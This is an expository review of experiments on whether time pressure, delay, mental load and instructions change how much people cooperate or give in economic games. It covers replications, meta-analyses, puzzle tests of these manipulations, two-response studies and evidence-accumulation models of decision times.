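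Isler and colleagues thought some people had answered late because they were unfamiliar with the on-screen slider that records contributions. In the earlier experiments, participants first saw the slider after the clock had started, so only the delay group had time to work out how to use it. The slider also started in the middle of the scale, which could have nudged hurried people towards giving half. Isler and colleagues removed the starting position and let everyone practise before they read about the game. They also told participants that they would forfeit any extra earnings from the task if they answered outside the time limit.

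The procedure got most participants to follow the time limits. Of the people under time pressure, 90.0% answered in time, and 92.7% of the delay group waited long enough. Decisions took an average of 6.9 seconds under time pressure and 32.9 seconds in the delay group. Because so few people broke the limits, excluding them no longer made much difference.

Participants read one of three sets of instructions. The short version, about 200 words long, closely followed the original experiment. The long version had 730 words and explained the payoffs with formulas and calculations, as economists' instructions often do. The third version replaced the calculations with an on-screen tool that showed what everyone would earn from different contributions. Isler and colleagues expected the long version to make everyone think analytically, which would reduce the effect of time pressure.

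| Instructions | Number of people | Time pressure minus delay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 314 | 7.44 points | −0.22 to 15.10 |
| On-screen tool | 313 | 4.75 points | −2.81 to 12.32 |
| Long | 308 | −0.49 points | −7.93 to 6.95 |

Isler and colleagues call this the first independent evidence that time pressure increases cooperation in a social dilemma. They base the claim mainly on the version with short instructions. The interval for that version just includes zero, but a test comparing the ranks of contributions instead of their averages was significant (*p* = 0.025). When they combined the short and tool versions, the difference was 6.09 points (interval 0.70 to 11.48).

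This is the best experimental support for the hypothesis since 2012 because it does not depend on dropping late answers, but it is still fairly weak. The average difference across all three versions is about 3.9 points, and the interval around it would again just include zero. The estimates for the short and long instructions are about eight points apart, but with some 300 people in each condition, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. So the experiment does not establish that long instructions suppress the effect, and without that assumption there is little reason to exclude the long version.

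The results also fit badly with the replication, which used short instructions too. If time pressure raised giving by seven or eight points among people who meet the deadline, the 21 laboratories should have found a difference of nearly three points with everyone included, but the top of their interval is below that. The results might differ because the replication tested students in laboratories, while the other experiment tested a broader public online, for much smaller sums. But the smaller experiment's interval also includes a true effect of one or two points, which would be compatible with both results.

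Even if everyone met a ten-second limit, they might not be acting on their first reaction. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports selfish reactions under extreme time pressure, which makes any difference in cooperation at ten seconds weaker evidence about impulse, whether cooperation rises or falls.

### The competing meta-analyses

Rand's 2016 meta-analysis found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition, which seems hard to reconcile with the replication. Part of the gap comes from how he expressed the result. The 17.3% is an increase relative to the starting level, or about six percentage points, and it excludes participants who did not comply. When everyone is included, the increase falls to about four points.

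It also covers every method of promoting intuition, and time pressure had a smaller effect than the others. For the time-pressure studies alone, Rand found an effect of 4.3 points among compliant participants and 1.3 points with everyone included. The 1.3-point estimate is within the replication's confidence interval, so the two sides' results on time pressure differed less than their conclusions did.

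In 2020 another team, which included several of Rand's earlier critics, published an updated meta-analysis of 82 experiments. It added 36 experiments, with 13,189 participants, to those Rand had used. The team counted only one-shot games in which players choose simultaneously, for real money and without deception, and they included participants who had not complied. They also readmitted experiments that announce the time limit in the instructions, which Rand had excluded because he thought the announcement might interfere with people's understanding of the game. Much of the data from such experiments came from Tinghög and colleagues, who had largely solved the problem of late answers.

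| Experiments | Participants who did not comply | More cooperation when experimenters promote intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Rand 2016, all methods | Excluded | About 6.1 points |
| Rand 2016, all methods | Included | About 4.2 points |
| Rand 2016, time pressure | Excluded | 4.3 points |
| Rand 2016, time pressure | Included | 1.3 points |
| 2020 update, all 82 experiments | Included | 2.19 points |
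| 2020 update, without six emotion experiments | Included | About 1 point |
| 2020 update, preregistered experiments | Included | 0.79 points |

The overall effect of 2.19 points is statistically significant, but results ranged from −9 to 32 points across experiments. The team estimated that about 62% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments. They traced most of this variation to six experiments, with 7% of the participants, in which researchers had told people to rely on emotion over reason. Such instructions raised cooperation by about 15 points. Time pressure raised it by 0.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and none of the other methods raised it significantly more than time pressure did.

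Without the six emotion experiments, the overall effect falls to about one point and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.076). The share of the variation that reflects real differences between experiments falls to about 20%. The remaining experiments therefore have fairly consistent results, with an effect close to zero.

The conclusion depends largely on whether the six emotion-instruction experiments belong in the average. Participants told to follow their emotions may take this as a request to be nice, which a ten-second limit doesn't suggest. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that only emotion instructions are strong enough to change how people think. But the hypothesis is about intuition in general and gave no reason to expect this one method to succeed where time pressure, mental load and recalled experiences fail. Adding that condition after seeing the results weakens the hypothesis.

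Rand replied in 2019, after reading an early version of the analysis. He combined the two sets of data and argued that the effect had disappeared because the team left out games in which players move one after the other. He thought these games should count when the second player can no longer influence the first. The team then tried several rules for including such games and the final rounds of repeated games. They found no significant effect under any of these rules once they had set the emotion experiments aside.

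Rand also argued that many null results come from experiments in which people ignored the time limit or misunderstood the game, and that better experiments should find much larger effects. The results of Isler and colleagues seem to support this reasonable expectation. But the team found only a slight and statistically insignificant tendency for effects to be larger where compliance was higher, both across all the experiments and in the time-pressure experiments alone. The replication had already found no effect among the people who understood the game.

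Experiments in which participants complied well with the time limit have not, on average, found a large effect. This counts against the idea that a large effect would appear if people answered on time, but it is not decisive, because these experiments also differ from the others in stakes, instructions and participants.

The team also repeated the analysis with only the compliant participants, as Rand had done in 2016, and the effect became significant again, even without the emotion experiments. Both sides would expect this result. Rand would say the exclusion removes people who weren't successfully rushed, while his critics would say it removes less generous people from one of the groups being compared. So the result can't settle the dispute, and neither can more experiments in which half the participants answer late.

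If an effect of one percentage point exists, very few studies could detect it. The team calculated that a single experiment would need at least 50,176 participants to have an 80% chance of finding it. For an effect of 1.8 points, the largest they considered plausible, it would need 15,486. The 2012 laboratory experiment had 211. An experiment of that size can reach statistical significance only if it overestimates such an effect many times over, which may be why the early results looked strong and later ones kept shrinking.

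The most defensible estimate is that time pressure increases cooperation by between zero and about one and a half percentage points, which is too small to matter in most practical situations. Capraro's 2024 meta-analysis still lists cooperation among the behaviours that intuition generally increases, and the 82 experiments also show an increase when averaged over every method, but neither result shows that people cooperate more when they must decide quickly.

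An average effect near zero is roughly what De Neys's account predicts. But the average could also be near zero because hurrying makes some people more generous and others less so. Similar results across laboratories don't rule this out, because each laboratory may have tested a similar mix of people. Time-limit experiments are poorly suited to settling the question, since each participant decides either quickly or slowly, and the experiment doesn't show what the same person would have done with the other amount of time.

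## Do time limits, mental load and writing prompts change how people think?

In experiments on fast and slow cooperation, researchers assume that a ten-second limit makes people rely more on intuition and that a ten-second wait makes them deliberate more. They can't confirm this from decision times, because someone can spend the wait watching the clock, and someone who answers in eight seconds may have thought hard the whole time.

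A better check is to use the same technique while people solve problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. More people should find the right answer if the technique increases deliberation, and more should choose the tempting one if it promotes intuition.

### Testing the techniques on puzzles

In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) ran this check on most of the commonly used techniques. They recruited 3,667 adults in the United Kingdom online and randomly assigned them to 18 conditions of about 200 people each. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice problems. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is how long it takes to cover half. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the right answer is 47.

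One of the two control groups only solved the problems, and the other first described an everyday object in four sentences. They scored about the same, so Isler and Yilmaz combined them. The table compares 14 techniques with this combined group. The effect size is the difference in scores, measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is about 1.6 problems.

| Technique | What participants did | Correct answers out of 5 | Effect size |
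|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Solved the problems, with or without a neutral writing task | 2.2 | – |
| **Meant to promote intuition** | | | |
| Recall of intuition | Wrote eight sentences about a time when intuition served them well | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| Emotion instruction | Relied on emotion instead of reason | 1.4 | −0.53 |
| Ten-second limit | Answered each problem within ten seconds | 1.6 | −0.38 |
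| Five-second limit | Answered each problem within five seconds | 1.5 | −0.46 |
| Lighter load | Memorised four dots in a 3 × 3 grid before each problem | 1.9 | −0.19 |
| Heavier load | Memorised five dots in a 4 × 4 grid before each problem | 1.9 | −0.23 |
| **Meant to promote deliberation** | | | |
| Recall of reasoning | Wrote eight sentences about a time when careful reasoning served them well | 2.3 | 0.06 |
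| Reason instruction | Relied on reason instead of emotion | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Ten-second wait | Could not answer for ten seconds | 2.2 | −0.01 |
| Twenty-second wait | Could not answer for twenty seconds | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Payment | Earned £0.20 for each correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Justification | Explained each answer in writing | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Short debiasing training | Answered three trick questions and saw the right answers | 2.7 | 0.31 |
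| Long debiasing training | Also read why people get them wrong and summarised the lessons | 3.2 | 0.58 |

The long training raised scores by about one problem, and the emotion instruction lowered them by slightly less than one. Both time limits also clearly lowered scores. The effects of mental load, payment and justification were small, with *p*-values between 0.007 and 0.04. With 14 comparisons, one or two results at the weaker end of that range could easily be due to chance. The two recall tasks, the two waits and the instruction to use reason had no detectable effect.

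*Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 1,748 people that gives better evidence that having to justify answers helps. It used four different puzzles, including one that asks what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the right one is second. People who had to justify their answers scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than those who just solved the puzzles, and people who received the long training scored 0.52 higher. Those who did both scored 0.54 higher, hardly more than with either alone. A twenty-second delay and a recall task again made no detectable difference.

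Participants in the 2020 experiment could ignore the delay, and 45% answered at least one puzzle too early. Those who always waited scored higher than those who did not, but this may be because reflective people are more likely to follow instructions. The later experiment made it impossible to answer early, and the wait still had no effect.

Recall tasks also have a dropout problem. In the larger experiment, about a third of the people who started one did not finish, compared with at most 6% in any other condition. If impatient people are more likely to quit, those who finish are no longer a random group. Rand, Greene and Nowak used similar prompts in their 2012 cooperation experiments, so it is hard to attribute the larger contributions they found to a change in how people were thinking.

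### Does a waiting group deliberate more than usual?

The control participants took about 90 seconds over the five problems, or 18 seconds each. A ten-second wait barely slowed people down, to about 100 seconds in total. A twenty-second wait slowed them to about 139 seconds, but they solved no more problems. In the 2020 experiment, the training raised scores even though trained participants spent only seven seconds longer on the four puzzles than the untrained control group. Knowing what kind of mistake to look for seems to have helped more than having extra time.

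People playing cooperation games may also take more than ten seconds without being told to. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in public good games. Calculated or confused?*, ran a public goods game in Heidelberg. Without a time limit, the typical participant took 16 seconds to decide and only 7% decided within seven seconds, so a ten-second wait would not have changed much for most participants. In the 21-laboratory replication, the delay groups averaged 22 to 34 seconds. The required wait may have slowed them, but nobody measured how long the same students would have taken without time constraints.

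Isler and Yilmaz conclude that brief delays and instructions to use reason "merely work as control groups". If so, an experiment that compares time pressure with time delay mainly compares hurried people with people thinking as they normally do. A difference between the groups would show the effect of hurrying. If the groups did not differ, as in the replication, that would not show that deliberating more than usual has no effect, because the experiment may not have made anyone deliberate more than usual.

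The same applies to the two-response design, which Isler and Yilmaz used in their last two conditions. They asked people to answer each problem within five seconds and then to reconsider it for at least ten. Participants' first answers were worse than the control group's, and their final answers were only about as good as the control group's.

People can deliberate without improving their puzzle scores. Someone who thinks the ball costs ten cents can spend twenty seconds becoming surer of it, and De Neys argues that deliberation usually confirms a first answer. A wait could also give people time to weigh fairness against money in a sharing game, which no arithmetic puzzle would detect. So the puzzle scores don't prove that people who waited thought no more than usual. But researchers who attribute a result to extra deliberation need some evidence that it took place, and for brief delays they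 have very little.

### Hurry and mistakes

Time pressure lowered puzzle scores, but it also made people careless. Three of the five problems each had two wrong answers that were not tempting, such as one penny for the ball. About 20% of the control group chose at least one of these answers, compared with 33% under the ten-second limit and 36% under the five-second limit. Mental load did not increase such errors. Some of the drop in scores under time pressure therefore came from misreading or guessing rather than from following an intuition.

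In a public goods game, careless choices can look like generosity or selfishness even when nobody has become kinder or meaner. Suppose people who understand the game give 30% of their money on average, and being rushed makes one in five people choose at random. Random choices average 50%, so the group's average rises to 34%. If people who understand the game give 70%, the same mistakes lower the average to 66%.

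In the standard game, researchers can't tell mistakes from generosity, because every mistake helps someone. For *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) designed a game in which some choices hurt everybody. Each of four players had $10. Contributing always benefited the others, and the first few dollars also benefited the giver. A player earned most by giving $3 in one version and $7 in the other. In both, the group earned most when everyone gave $9.

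The same contribution can then mean different things in the two versions. In the $3 version, a player who gives $5 instead of $3 loses 50 cents and each of the other three gains 50 cents, so the choice could be generous. In the $7 version, a player who gives $5 instead of $7 loses 50 cents, and so does each of the others. Recalde and colleagues counted this as a mistake because neither a selfish nor a generous person has a reason to do it.

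They first let 160 students decide at their own pace. In the $3 version, faster students gave more than slower ones, as in Rand, Greene and Nowak's data. In the $7 version, faster students gave less. Students who decided faster than the median of about 42 seconds made 73% of the mistakes.

Recalde and colleagues had another 160 students either decide within 35 seconds or wait at least 35 seconds before answering. For these students, the researchers changed the payoffs so that giving all $10 was also a mistake. Hurried students who missed the deadline earned nothing, but only 5 of the 80 missed it. The table shows the average contributions of the hurried and delayed students.

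| | Giving $3 is most profitable | Giving $7 is most profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Decided within 35 seconds | $5.85 | $5.55 |
| Waited at least 35 seconds | $5.43 | $7.38 |

Students who waited gave about $2 more in the version where it paid to give more. Hurried students gave about the same in both versions, as if they had not taken in the payoffs, and made about two-thirds of the mistakes. When all the students later played ten more rounds without time limits, contributions fell in the $3 version and rose in the $7 version. Learning from mistakes explains both changes, whereas growing selfishness could explain only the fall.

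These students had to read a large table of payoffs, which gave them more chances to make mistakes than the usual short instructions do. So Recalde and colleagues also ran a simpler game with 76 students who chose their own pace. When giving everything was best for both the giver and the group, faster students gave $2.86 of their $8 and slower ones gave $6.07. In the ordinary version, where giving nothing earns the giver the most, faster students gave slightly less than slower ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Fast choosers therefore often overlooked the incentives even in a simple game, but their mistakes did not make them look more generous in the ordinary version.

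Goeschl and Lohse tested more directly whether hurrying confuses people. In part of their experiment, each player's three partners were computer programs whose contributions the experimenters had fixed in advance. Giving money to such a group costs the player and helps nobody, so players who do it have probably misunderstood. Among the 128 students who began with this task, 50% of those without a time limit contributed something, compared with 53% of those with a seven-second limit. The difference could easily be due to chance, but groups of 64 are too small to rule out an increase of 15 percentage points.

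When Goeschl and Lohse raised the penalty for missing the deadline, hurried players gave the computers about 36% of their money, compared with 25% among players without a limit. The evidence for this increase is weak (*p*-values of 0.05 and 0.08 for two kinds of penalty), but it suggests that stronger penalties, which can make more people answer on time, may also make people more confused.

With human partners, the seven-second limit lowered contributions from 56% to 47% (*p* = 0.097). Goeschl and Lohse found this drop mainly among players who had given nothing to the computers and so seemed to understand the game. If this holds up, time pressure may make people more selfish, and confused players can hide that effect as well as create a false one. But the pattern disappeared under the harshest penalty, so it needs another test.

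Asking comprehension questions afterwards does not fully solve the problem, because a hurried player can work out the game while answering them. Isler and colleagues therefore put time limits on the comprehension questions too in their 2018 cooperation experiment, and assigned these independently of the time limits on the contribution. They concluded that misunderstanding did not explain their results. Their participants had also read the rules before the clock started, which is probably why time pressure confused them less than it confused students who had to read a payoff table under a time limit.

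### Load and random choices

Memorising a pattern takes up working memory, which people need in order to follow an argument or compare several outcomes. Researchers expect them to rely on intuition instead, because it needs less working memory. Isler and Yilmaz showed online participants a pattern of dots in a grid only while they held down two keys at opposite ends of the keyboard, to stop them from photographing it. Participants later picked out the right pattern about 85% of the time, so most of them were trying to remember it.

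Load might also make choices more random without changing what people want. Three experiments on risky bets, waiting for money and strategic games tested this by having the same people choose with and without a second task. Load mostly made their choices less consistent and changed their preferences much less. Load didn't increase odd answers in the puzzles, but it could still make choices more random, because a person torn between giving and keeping can waver without misreading anything.

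Mieth and colleagues found that people cooperate less under mental load. This is compatible with a selfish first impulse, but it is weaker evidence for one than it appears, because load may make choices more random. More random choices would lower cooperation if most people normally cooperate. Participants under load also became somewhat more willing to punish partners whatever those partners had done, as one would expect if they were paying less attention to the partners' behaviour.

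### Instructions that suggest an answer

The emotion instruction lowered puzzle scores more than any other technique, but this may be a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants, rather than a result of thinking less. Participants read that relying on feelings produces emotionally satisfying decisions. After reading this, someone solving an arithmetic problem may stop calculating, and a player in a sharing game may take it as a request to be nice.

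Isler and Yilmaz also asked participants how much they had relied on reason and on gut feeling. People told to use reason rated themselves much more reflective than the control group did, by 0.93 standard deviations, but solved no more problems. People under mental load solved fewer problems than the control group but rated themselves just as reflective. Instructions can therefore change how people describe their thinking without changing how they think, and self-ratings are a poor way to check whether these techniques work.

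Comparing techniques gives the best evidence of a demand effect. In the puzzles, the emotion instruction and the time limits lowered scores by similar amounts. In the 2020 meta-analysis of cooperation, emotion instructions raised contributions by about 15 percentage points and time pressure by only 0.6. If both worked by reducing deliberation, their effects on cooperation should have been much closer. Most of the 15 points probably come from something else in the instruction, such as the suggestion that good decisions feel good. The comparison is rough because different people solved the puzzles and played the games, but the gap is large.

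Isler and Yilmaz found no sign that any technique changed people's tendency to present themselves favourably, as measured by a standard questionnaire. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, when any effect could have worn off. The puzzles also gave them no opportunity to look kind.

Similar doubts apply to the techniques that increased deliberation. In their 2020 paper, Isler and colleagues warn that asking people to justify a choice about helping others may lead them to choose whatever looks good. A player who has to write down why she kept $4 may find it easier to give the money away. Researchers can't pay people for accuracy when a choice has no correct answer, and paying them for selfish or generous choices would change the game.

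Debiasing training is more promising because its examples have nothing to do with sharing. They include how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah) and whether sharks or horses kill more people. But the training may partly teach people to spot trick questions, which would raise puzzle scores without making them more reflective about anything else. *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief* (Bayrak, Sümer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That suggests a broader effect, but careful thought can help people find the right answer about a conspiracy theory, as it can with a puzzle, whereas a decision about how much to give has no right answer. The on-screen reminder to "pause and reconsider your initial answer" could also suggest to people who had planned to give that they were making a mistake.

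### Which comparisons support a claim about deliberation?

Time-pressure experiments can provide evidence of how hurry affects choices if researchers assign the time limit at random, keep people who answer late in the analysis, and use a game simple enough that few people misread it. To attribute the result to less deliberation, researchers also have to rule out mistakes. Recalde and colleagues did this with a version of the game in which mistakes and generosity have opposite effects. Mental load is a useful second test because it does not produce the same careless errors. If time pressure and load both moved choices in the same direction, even where random answers would move them the other way, reduced deliberation would be the most likely explanation.

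To show what more deliberation does, an experiment must increase it and compare the results with those of a group that decides normally. Brief delays, recall tasks and instructions to use reason don't meet this requirement. Debiasing training is currently the best candidate, but few of the cooperation experiments have used anything like it. Instructions to rely on emotion change behaviour, but their effect on generosity could come as easily from the wording as from intuition.

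All of these techniques also involve only very brief deliberation. People spent about 18 seconds on a puzzle without a time limit and 28 seconds with the longer wait, and even the long training took only a few minutes. Isler and Yilmaz point out that longer delays may matter when a situation provokes strong emotion. They cite an experiment in which people who waited 15 minutes rejected fewer offers in the ultimatum game, possibly because their anger had faded. But anger can fade while someone is thinking about something else, so deliberation may not explain that result. People who spend thirty seconds alone at a screen also don't have the days of thought, further information and conversations with others that important moral decisions often allow.

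## Do people change their choice when they get time to think?

Most time-limit experiments can't show whether thinking changes anyone's mind, because each participant chooses only once. The two-response design avoids this by having each person choose before and after reflecting.

### Two answers from each person

Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, collected such pairs of choices in seven studies with about 750 people. In each round, participants memorised a pattern of crosses in a grid, then saw two options and had between two and six seconds to pick one. After picking out the pattern from four alternatives, they saw the same options again with no time limit. In four of the studies, they had to wait at least ten seconds before giving their second answer. Either answer could determine what they earned.

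In the dictator game, participants chose between two divisions of 100 points, such as 61/39 and 51/49. In the ultimatum game, they accepted or rejected offers of one to four points out of ten. In the public goods game, two players each contributed 100 points or nothing. Bago and colleagues counted choosing the more equal division, contributing, and rejecting a low offer as prosocial, although people may also reject offers out of spite.

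| Game | Limit for first answer | Wait before second | Unchanged | Turned prosocial | Turned selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 4 seconds | None | 82.4% | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| Dictator | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | 88.1% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Dictator | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 82.7% | 12.0% | 5.4% |
| Ultimatum | 3 seconds | None | 85.6% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| Ultimatum | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 85.5% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
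| Public goods | 6 seconds | None | 83.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Public goods | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 74.8% | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| All seven studies | | | 83.1% | 8.8% | 8.1% |

Selfish choices made up 54% of first answers. About 85% of the final selfish choices and 81% of the final prosocial ones repeated the first answer. If everyone had a generous first impulse that reflection then overcame, nearly all first answers would have been generous, and selfish choices would have appeared mostly in the second round.

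Half of the rounds had no conflict, because the option that paid the participant more was also the fairer or more cooperative one. Participants chose that option 87% of the time on their first answer, so they were not just guessing under pressure.

The public goods game is a partial exception. People kept most of their first choices, but in both studies more choices changed from prosocial to selfish than the reverse, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Across the two studies, people reversed about 34% of their cooperative first choices and 13% of their selfish ones, and cooperation fell by about six percentage points. That drop is larger than time limits alone have produced, perhaps because participants also had to remember a pattern. Carelessness probably doesn't explain it, since people made about as many mistakes after reflection as before in the rounds without a conflict.

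### Do people repeat themselves to look consistent?

Someone who has just chosen to share may stick with that choice to seem consistent, so the two-response design could underestimate the effect of thinking. Bago and colleagues checked this by having separate groups answer only once, without a time limit. If a wish to seem consistent distorted the second answers, those answers should differ from the single ones. The share of selfish choices differed by seven percentage points in the dictator game, three in the ultimatum game and four in the public goods game, and none of the differences was significant.

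This check is limited because it also compares averages. If the wish to be consistent stopped equal numbers of people from switching in each direction, the averages would still match. The people who answered only once also didn't think for long. In the dictator game, they typically took 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for the hurried first answers.

People who find a choice difficult may also answer differently the second time without having thought any harder. To separate this wavering from deliberation, researchers would need another group that answers twice under pressure. So the 17% of choices that changed could underestimate or overestimate how often deliberation changes a choice.

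In *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023), 556 participants decided whether to give a dollar to another person and could revise the decision for a minute. The recipient got between 0 and 10 dollars for each dollar given, depending on the question. Participants changed their choice in about 18% of the questions, close to the rate in the two-response studies.

The direction of the changes depended on the exchange rate. In dictator games, giving fell by 5.1 percentage points between the first and last choice when the rate was 0.5 or less, and rose by 4.4 points when it was 3 or more. In prisoner's dilemmas, giving fell by 6.7 points at rates up to 2 and rose by 2.4 points at rates of 4 and above. Kessler and colleagues found the same pattern when they ignored first choices that people corrected within five seconds, and when they dropped people whose first choices did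 not respond to the exchange rate. This makes it less likely that the pattern came from mindless first clicks.

These results suggest that corrections follow a systematic pattern once researchers vary how much good a gift does, whereas Bago and colleagues conclude that there is none. The results may also help explain why reflection has so little effect in the standard public goods game. In that game, the other players together gain three dollars for every dollar that contributing costs the giver, which is in the range where reflection switched from reducing cooperation to increasing it in the prisoner's dilemmas.

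### Why a fast choice need not be an intuitive one

Before researchers collected two answers from each person, many of them assumed that fast choices were intuitive. Rand, Greene and Nowak, for example, began with the finding that people who decided faster contributed more. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that even if intuition is fast, a fast choice need not be intuitive, because it may just be easy.

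In evidence-accumulation models, a person keeps a running total of how much better one option seems than the other, and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) write each small step as *R*(*t* + 1) = *R*(*t*) + *v* + *s*(*t*), where *R* is the running total, *v* is the average strength of the person's preference for the selfish option, and *s* is random noise.

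Suppose the total starts at 0, and the person keeps the money if the total reaches +2 and shares it if the total reaches −2. On average, the total rises by 1 a second for a strongly selfish person, falls by 1 a second for a strongly generous person, and does not change for an undecided person. If the noise over one second has a standard deviation of 1, the standard formulas for this process give the following results.

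| Person | Average decision time | How often the person keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly selfish | 1.9 seconds | 98% |
| Undecided | 4.0 seconds | 50% |
| Strongly generous | 1.9 seconds | 2% |

All three people decide the same way, and the undecided one is slow only because neither option is clearly better. If 60 players out of 100 are strongly generous, 20 are strongly selfish and 20 are undecided, about three-quarters of the quick deciders share, compared with half of the slow ones, so generosity looks intuitive. With 60 selfish players and 20 generous ones, selfishness would look intuitive instead.

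Krajbich and colleagues showed that they could produce either result at will. They had 175 students in Zurich play the four-player public goods game three times, with a different return on contributions each time. At the highest return, each unit contributed paid 0.9 to every player, including the contributor, so giving a unit cost the contributor only 0.1.

| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
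|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5, as in the 2012 experiments | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster students gave less when giving was unattractive and more when it was attractive. The difference at the middle return could be due to chance, but it goes in the opposite direction from the 2012 result. If speed revealed a cooperative intuition, faster students should have given more in all three versions.

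Confusion doesn't explain this pattern well. Recalde and colleagues found that fast deciders often overlooked the incentives, but here the faster half responded to the return much more strongly than the slower half. The decision screen showed the students in Zurich what they would earn by giving everything or nothing, and Krajbich and colleagues excluded those who failed the comprehension questions. A fast decision can therefore reflect carelessness in one experiment and an easy choice in another.

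In a dictator game with 25 people, selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. But people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more often someone chose it, the faster they made selfish choices relative to generous ones. When Krajbich and colleagues compared choices in which people's preferences were equally strong, the difference in speed disappeared.

Rand accepted much of this criticism. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, found that people were quicker to give everything or nothing than to give amounts in between, as one would expect if slowness came from conflicting wishes. Experimentally promoting intuition increased cooperation, but it did not make choices more extreme or people feel less torn, which suggests that conflict and reflection are different things.

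The criticism applies only to decision times that people choose. Experimenters who randomly assign time limits do not infer intuition from speed, and Krajbich and colleagues say their results do not affect the evidence from those experiments. Evans and Rand (2018) still interpreted that evidence as favouring intuitive cooperation, but the 2020 meta-analysis of 82 experiments estimated that the effect of time pressure was close to zero.

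### Selfish and generous people

If fast choices reflect strong preferences, generous people should be quick to cooperate and selfish people quick to defect. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* (Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, 2020) tested this by pooling eight studies with 5,232 people who had decided at their own pace. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs. Researchers measure it with a separate series of choices about dividing points and express it as an angle, with larger angles for more generous people. They conventionally call people above 22.5 degrees prosocial and those below individualists.

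Prosocial people who took longer to decide cooperated less, while individualists who took longer cooperated more. Averaging the two groups would hide both relationships, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether cooperative decisions are fast or slow.

These comparisons are between different people, so they don't show that thinking makes generous people meaner or selfish people kinder. As Andrighetto and colleagues point out, prosocial people who decide slowly are probably less firmly prosocial than those who decide quickly, and they might have given the same answer if rushed. Slow deciders did choose less extreme contributions, but this accounted for only part of the pattern, and the evidence for even that part was mild.

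Chen and Krajbich could test whether individuals changed their choices, because each of their 102 participants decided under every time condition. The participants made 200 choices in small dictator games, such as whether to take 95 and leave the other person 18, or take 85 and leave 21. They had to make 50 choices within two seconds and 50 after a ten-second wait, and made the rest at their own pace. For each condition, Chen and Krajbich estimated how much each participant disliked getting more than the other person.

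Under time pressure, generous people became more generous (*p* = 0.024) and selfish people more selfish (*p* = 0.041). After a delay, selfish people became less selfish (*p* = 0.004), while generous people became slightly less generous, a change that could be due to chance. Some of the change after a delay may be a statistical artefact, because people who look unusually selfish in one set of choices tend to look less so in another. This can't explain the result under time pressure, where people moved further from the middle.

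The simple accumulation model predicts the reverse. Time pressure makes people settle for less evidence, which moves the thresholds closer together. With thresholds at +1 and −1, the strongly selfish person in the example would keep the money 88% of the time instead of 98%, because noise would determine more of the choices. Generous people would also become less consistent, so selfish and generous people would behave more alike.

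Chen and Krajbich solve this by letting people start closer to the option they usually prefer. Suppose a habitually selfish person starts at +0.5 and finds both options equally appealing. The chance of keeping the money is then the distance from the lower threshold to the starting point, divided by the distance between the thresholds. With thresholds at +2 and −2, that is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5%. Under time pressure, with thresholds at +1 and −1, it is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%. With more time and thresholds at +4 and −4, it falls to 56%. By the same arithmetic, a generous person who starts at −0.5 shares 75% of the time under pressure and 56% with more time.

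They estimated each person's starting point from the choices made without time limits, and it predicted how the person's generosity differed between the hurried and the delayed choices. A model with these starting points fitted better than one without them for 71 of the 102 people. The evidence for what happens during a delay is weaker, because many people probably decided well before the ten seconds were over.

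*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* reports that time pressure lowered the average share of generous choices slightly in one experiment, from 41% to 37%, but not in either of two replications it also describes. These results are hard to reconcile with an automatic preference that everyone shares.

### What is left of the shared first impulse?

In these games, some people start out inclined to be selfish and others to be generous. Research on honesty finds a similar divide between habitual cheaters and habitual truth-tellers. This is a problem for both the traditional view that reason restrains selfishness and the opposing view that reason undermines kindness, because both assume that most people start with the same inclination. Chen and Krajbich's results suggest that a little more time makes selfish people less selfish and generous people less generous.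 If so, whether it makes a group more or less generous on average depends on who is in the group.

It isn't clear that hurry also strengthens people's existing leanings when they decide whether to cooperate. If it did, hurry should have raised contributions to public goods games in the replication's most generous laboratories and lowered them in the least generous ones. Neither effect was detectable, but with only about 170 people in each laboratory, the replication could easily have missed a small difference.

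The evidence is consistent with a weaker form of the social heuristics hypothesis. The hypothesis attributes impulses to experience, so some people's first impulse can be selfish. The two public goods studies by Bago and colleagues also support its prediction that reflection reduces cooperation more often than it increases it. But most of the selfish choices in those studies were selfish from the start, so calculation in the moment can't have produced them. The hypothesis can explain them only as selfish habits.

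The two-response studies also don't show that deliberation has no effect in general, because participants saw the same payoffs twice and learned nothing new in between. Even so, people in the study by Kessler and colleagues came to give less when a gift did little good and more when it did a lot. Total generosity is a poor measure of that change, since someone who stops giving away a dollar that benefits nobody and starts giving one that brings a stranger ten dollars does much more good without giving more money.

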